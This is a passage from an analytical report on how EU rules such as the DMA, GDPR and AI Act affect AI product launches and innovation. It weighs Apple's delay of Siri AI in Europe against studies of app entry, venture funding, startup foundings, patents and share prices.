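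The comparison does not show why Apple found the duty unacceptable. Apple may have feared for its users' security or wanted to keep competitors from replacing Siri on its most important product. Either motive would lead it to launch on Macs and hold back on iPhones. The security explanation is somewhat less convincing because Macs already let people install software from outside Apple's store and give that software access to many of their files.

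Siri AI is also unavailable in China, where the DMA does not apply. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* attributes its absence from both markets to regulatory issues. A separate obstacle in China does not weaken the evidence about the obstacle in Europe.

Products can also launch late for reasons other than regulation. MacRumors reported that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a US lawsuit over Siri's delayed launch there. Because a product may be late everywhere, researchers have to compare launch dates across regions to measure the effect of European rules.

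#### Whether to trust the stated reason

A company in a dispute with a regulator gains from blaming the rule for a delayed launch. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, described critics who saw Apple's announcement as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU. EU officials received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused Brussels of denying them the technology. If such pressure leads the EU to weaken Apple's obligations, the company benefits with every later feature too, so giving up some sales now could be worthwhile.

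European sales matter to Apple. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of its revenue in 2025, according to PhoneArena, although Apple's "Europe" also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. Scott Morton expects Apple to lose European customers if Android phones offer a choice of capable assistants. Delaying Siri AI in Europe may also become more expensive for Apple. The assistant launched as a free feature, but by November Apple was testing paid upgrades for people who exceed a daily limit.

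Apple's willingness to bear these costs suggests that the duty affected its decision, but does not show that Apple could not have complied. Meta's 2024 explanation is harder to accept in full, because the company later launched its assistant without the European training data it had called necessary for a good product.

### Who loses and who gains

A five-month delay harms users much less than a permanent absence. Apple Intelligence and Meta AI both eventually launched, though Meta AI had fewer functions. iPhone Mirroring has been missing for two years, which is closer to a permanent loss for people who replace their phones every few years. Siri AI could still be either delayed or permanently absent, since Apple says it hopes to launch it in the EU but has given no date.

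European iPhone users can still use ChatGPT and other assistants as ordinary apps, so they lose only the deeper functions. Competitors have gained little so far. The DMA entitles them to the features that Apple's own services use, but as long as Apple keeps Siri AI off EU iPhones, it does not have to share the access that only Siri AI would need. The delay does give competitors time, because Siri cannot become the habitual choice of European iPhone users before competitors are able to compete.

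If Apple does open the iPhone, the benefits could be larger. Scott Morton argues that guaranteed access to phones would raise the expected return from starting or funding an AI company in Europe, and could attract investment that would otherwise go to the United States. This is a prediction, and American companies such as OpenAI are well placed to use the same access. Still, a rule could delay one company's product while encouraging others to invest, and a list of late launches would not include that investment.

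### What a count of launches would need

These cases are well known because the products were late, so they don't show what share of all launches was delayed. Ten delays among 12 launches would be a much higher rate than ten among 500. The cases also all come from two very large companies, and the DMA does not bind startups.

A systematic count of delayed launches would start with a list of AI products chosen without regard to their European launch dates. For each product, researchers would record when it became available in each country, in which languages and with which functions. They would compare the EU with countries such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which Apple's exclusion of the 27 member states does not cover. They would also need launches from before the rules applied, to see how common delays were then. The first iPhone went on sale in the United States in June 2007 and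 in Germany that November, long before the GDPR or the DMA.

The average delay is harder to measure when some products have not launched. By 18 November 2026, EU iPhone users had waited 65 days for Siri AI, and it had not yet arrived. Recording 65 days as the final delay would understate it, and leaving Siri AI out would bias the average towards products that arrived quickly. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts the wait so far without assuming that it is over. However, it would miss any product that a company abandoned before announcing it.

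## What studies of the GDPR and the AI Act have found

If rules lead companies to abandon many products before announcing them, totals that researchers can count, such as apps released, startups founded or patents filed, should fall. The hard part is estimating what those totals would have been without the rules.

Many studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in a place that adopted a rule and subtract the change over the same period in a place that did not. Suppose startup foundings rise from 100 to 110 a year in the EU and from 100 to 130 in the United States. The estimated effect is 10 minus 30, a relative decline of 20 foundings a year, even though EU foundings rose.

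The method works only if foundings would have changed equally in both places without the rule. The estimate is unreliable if the two places were already growing at different rates, if something else affected one of them at the same time, or if the rule also affected the comparison group. The GDPR, for example, binds American companies that serve Europeans, so it may have changed what they do at home.

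### Earlier rules

Some of the best evidence that rules can reduce innovation comes from French labour law, which imposes extra rules on companies once they reach 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that companies just below this threshold were less likely to innovate, apparently because growing would bring new costs. The paper estimated the loss at roughly 5% of total innovation, a figure that depends on its model of the economy. A French company can avoid those rules by staying small, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system does.

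#### Apps after the GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The number of apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers could not tell in advance which ones would succeed. Fewer apps were launched after the GDPR, and their combined use, relative to the size of the market, fell by almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the fall in entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

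The study has no good comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, as did 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. The GDPR may have affected developers everywhere, or something else may have caused the apps to leave.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, proposed that Google had itself removed many of the apps that disappeared from its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was also acting against apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apple's store had no similar drop in its total number of apps. Janßen's team had noted that apps were more likely to leave if they asked for sensitive data or had received few updates, and took this as a sign that the GDPR was responsible. Google's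 clean-up could also explain both patterns.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store. But entry began falling on both stores before the GDPR applied, possibly because developers anticipated the law or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven reported not launching an app they had developed. These answers are direct evidence of some regulatory chill, but they do not show how much of the decline it caused.

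#### Venture capital after the GDPR

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* Using deals from 2014 to 2019, they compared Europe with the United States, and industries that depend heavily on data with those that depend on it less. If investors had lost interest in all European startups for a reason unrelated to the GDPR, both kinds of industry would have suffered, so the second comparison would have removed the effect. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with US investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

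Some of the 19.2% decline may have been a change in who invested rather than a loss of funding for European startups. A startup that raised money from Americans and Europeans together, instead of from Americans alone, would add to the measured decline without necessarily losing any money. An earlier version of the paper, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), found that such joint deals became about 37% more likely, with no statistically significant fall in European deals by EU investors.

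Summaries of that earlier version, such as NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), report a 21% fall in European deals led by US investors. That estimate counts a different kind of deal and comes from a simpler comparison of the EU and the United States, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. The NBER summary also reported that US investors' pullback eased over time, as one would expect if they had partly been waiting to see how the law worked.

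The GDPR seems to have hurt small firms more than large ones. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries, which found that profits fell by an average of 8% after the GDPR at companies heavily exposed to EU markets. The effect was larger for small technology firms, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. That supports the argument about fixed costs, although lower profits do not always lead a company to develop fewer products.

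### AI startups after the 2021 proposal

For the AI Act, the most direct evidence of chill comes from a master's thesis completed in Italy in December 2025. It uses Crunchbase, a database of companies, to compare the founding of more than 55,000 AI startups between 2005 and 2023. After the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, foundings in the EU fell significantly relative to those in the United States. The GDPR seems to have had only a slight and temporary effect.

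The American boom after ChatGPT could produce the same result. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, and the data run through 2023. If the boom raised foundings more in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies and their investors are, the method would show a European decline even if the AI Act had no effect. A gap that opened by October 2022 would be better evidence of the Act's effect, because ChatGPT could not have caused it.

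The two students also compared Europe with the rest of the world and still found a European decline. That makes it less likely that a boom in the United States alone explains the result, but the boom may have been stronger in some other countries than in Europe too. A boom also doesn't rule out an effect of the Act, since Europeans might have founded more companies in response to ChatGPT if they had expected lighter rules.

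Counting startups has its own problems. A database may add a young company only when it raises money or attracts press coverage, which makes the counts for the latest years too low. Janßen's team had the same problem with new apps and addressed it by comparing each group of apps at the same age. If European startups take longer than American ones to enter Crunchbase, the last years of data will exaggerate the European decline. A count also gives a two-person chatbot business the same weight as a company like Mistral, and it depends on which companies call themselves AI companies, a label that became more attractive after 2022.

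### AI patents

Tomić and Dragičević's results were much more favourable to Europe. They selected about 102,000 applications in core areas of AI, such as neural networks and machine learning, from 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They also studied computer security and cryptography, where they expected the GDPR to affect invention. The table shows how much applications grew after the AI Act was proposed and after the GDPR took effect.

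| Patent applications | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI, 2021 compared with the 2016–20 average | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |
| Core AI, "high quality" only | +126.7% | +104.9% | |
| Privacy technology, 2019–22 compared with 2015–17 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Privacy technology, "high quality" only | +70.9% | +44.2% | |

The EU's AI patents grew faster than America's but slightly slower than the rest of the world's. The comparison is weak mainly because it includes only one year after the proposal, 2021. Inventors filed some of that year's applications before the April proposal, and many of the others must have come from research already under way. The baseline is also an average of five years in which AI patenting was growing quickly, so some of the 97.9% increase came before the proposal.

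When Tomić and Dragičević repeated their test with a false date three years earlier, they still found a change in AI patents. They interpret this as companies anticipating the law, since the EU had been publishing AI strategies and guidelines since 2018. The same change would appear if European AI research had been speeding up for other reasons.

The quality filter is also questionable because it mainly measures international collaboration. It keeps only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries, so it would exclude a valuable invention by a company and its engineers in Paris but keep a minor one by a team spread over three countries. In privacy technology, the filter turns a European deficit into a lead, from which Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the GDPR may have discouraged low-value filings while better inventions continued.

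Many software companies never file patents, so a patent count misses them. The result also depends on which patents are counted. The GDPR gives companies a reason to buy security and encryption, so growth in those fields may be a response to the law. An advertising startup that never opened because of the GDPR would probably not have filed security or encryption patents.

#### Do European inventors leave?

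Tomić and Dragičević also used patents to test the claim that American companies capture European talent. Each year from 2018 to 2022, European applicants filed about 22 to 47 more AI patents with US-based inventors than American applicants filed with EU-based inventors.

However, the records give the inventor's country of residence, so the comparison shows where companies' inventors live but not whether they emigrated. If an engineer moves from Munich to California and invents something for Google, the patent lists a US-based inventor and a US applicant.

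#### A synthetic Europe

The United States may be a poor guide to what would have happened in Europe, so Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places that resembled the EU before the event. For AI, the mix was about half United States, with smaller shares of the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland. After the proposal, core AI's share of patents in the EU was 3.8 percentage points higher than in the mix.

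To see whether chance could explain that gap, they repeated the calculation for each of 11 other countries, as though each had proposed the Act. The EU ranked seventh of the 12, which gives a p-value of 0.58, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The EU's gap was ordinary, so the test is not evidence that the Act encouraged or discouraged AI patents.

The test also could not have produced a result below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, because with 12 places in the ranking, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.08. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that a single year of data prevents stronger claims.

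The EU was also subsidizing chips and AI research, and this support rose so closely with regulation that the two researchers could not separate the effects. If EU policy did make European AI patents grow faster, the subsidies may have been the cause rather than the regulation.

### How much of the research gap regulation explains

Tomić and Dragičević attribute only 1.7% of the gap between European and American research spending to regulation. They used data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 to estimate how much six factors explain differences in research spending as a share of GDP. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12% and market size for 8%.

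Together with regulation, these shares add up to about 155% because, as Tomić and Dragičević explain, the factors overlap. For instance, countries with fragmented capital markets may also have little venture capital, so the calculation can count part of the same difference twice. The 1.7% therefore does not mean that other causes explain the remaining 98.3%.

A bigger weakness is the measure of regulation, the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which covers things like state ownership, licences and barriers to entering a market. A country could adopt a strict privacy or AI law and keep much the same score. The low percentage suggests that these older kinds of rules explain little of the gap, but the effect of the GDPR and the AI Act remains largely unmeasured. Most of the data also come from before the GDPR applied.

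Treating venture capital as a separate cause could also understate the harm from regulation. If the GDPR made American investors more cautious, as Jin and colleagues found, some of its harm would be attributed to venture capital.

Research spending in the EU rose from an average of 2.13% of GDP in 2018–20 to 2.22% in 2021–23, while in the United States it rose from 3.21% to 3.55%. The gap between them had been widening since 2005, and Tomić and Dragičević found no acceleration when the EU adopted or proposed its laws. That counts against a large and sudden effect, though a small effect confined to AI could easily be missed in national totals.

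In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) made a much higher estimate, calculating that regulation could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30%. They assumed that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy would halve the exposure to AI of the work those rules affect, but did not measure whether the rules have that effect. The gains are only around 1% over five years, so a 30% reduction would be about 0.3 percentage points.

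### Share prices and medical devices

Another IMF working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), uses an event study to examine how investors reacted to the Act. An event study compares a company's share return around an announcement with the return expected without it, usually based on the movement of the whole market. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it.

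The paper concludes that investors valued experience with EU rules. It compares companies with each other, so it does not show that the Act raised the value of AI companies as a whole. Experienced companies would also have had higher returns than others if every company had lost value but the experienced ones had lost less.

A higher share price also does not necessarily mean more innovation. It reflects the profits investors expect, and a company can become more profitable because it builds better products or because the rules keep competitors away. The paper also found that companies with a strong EU presence and growing AI staff earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers were less established there, which fits either explanation. Share prices also do not directly measure the effect on startups, which may find compliance hardest but usually have no publicly traded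 shares.

Medical devices are a useful test because many AI products in healthcare will count as high-risk. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) compared device approvals, patent filings and venture funding over six years, before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. Averages for EU and non-EU countries differed in the OECD data, but this does not show that the Act caused the difference, because countries can differ for many reasons.

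The finding is evidence against an immediate collapse in AI healthcare products, but weaker evidence against slower effects, because a device approved in 2022 may have been in development for years. The EU's stricter general law on medical devices also began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. That law could also have changed approvals, which makes any effect of the AI proposal harder to isolate.

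### How the results can coexist

Startup numbers can fall while patents rise because different companies can account for the two changes. A founder who decides not to start a business building chatbots for shops would probably not have filed a patent, while a large industrial company may file dozens for its existing products. If compliance costs kept some newcomers out, established companies with experience of EU rules could also become more valuable, as the share-price study found.

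The studies do not establish that account, though it is possible. The relative fall in the number of companies founded might be due to the American boom, the patents might come from earlier research, and the higher share returns might reflect investors' confidence in well-run companies. The healthcare result is consistent with either account, because an industry used to strict rules may react less to a new one than software startups do.

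All four AI Act studies also measure reactions to the Act's proposal or announcement, before companies had to comply with any of it. Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models after the 2021 draft, and the high-risk duties still do not apply. If the proposal discouraged founders, some may have been reacting to uncertainty that later guidance could reduce. Where researchers found no effect, companies may have seen little reason to change their plans for duties that were still years away.
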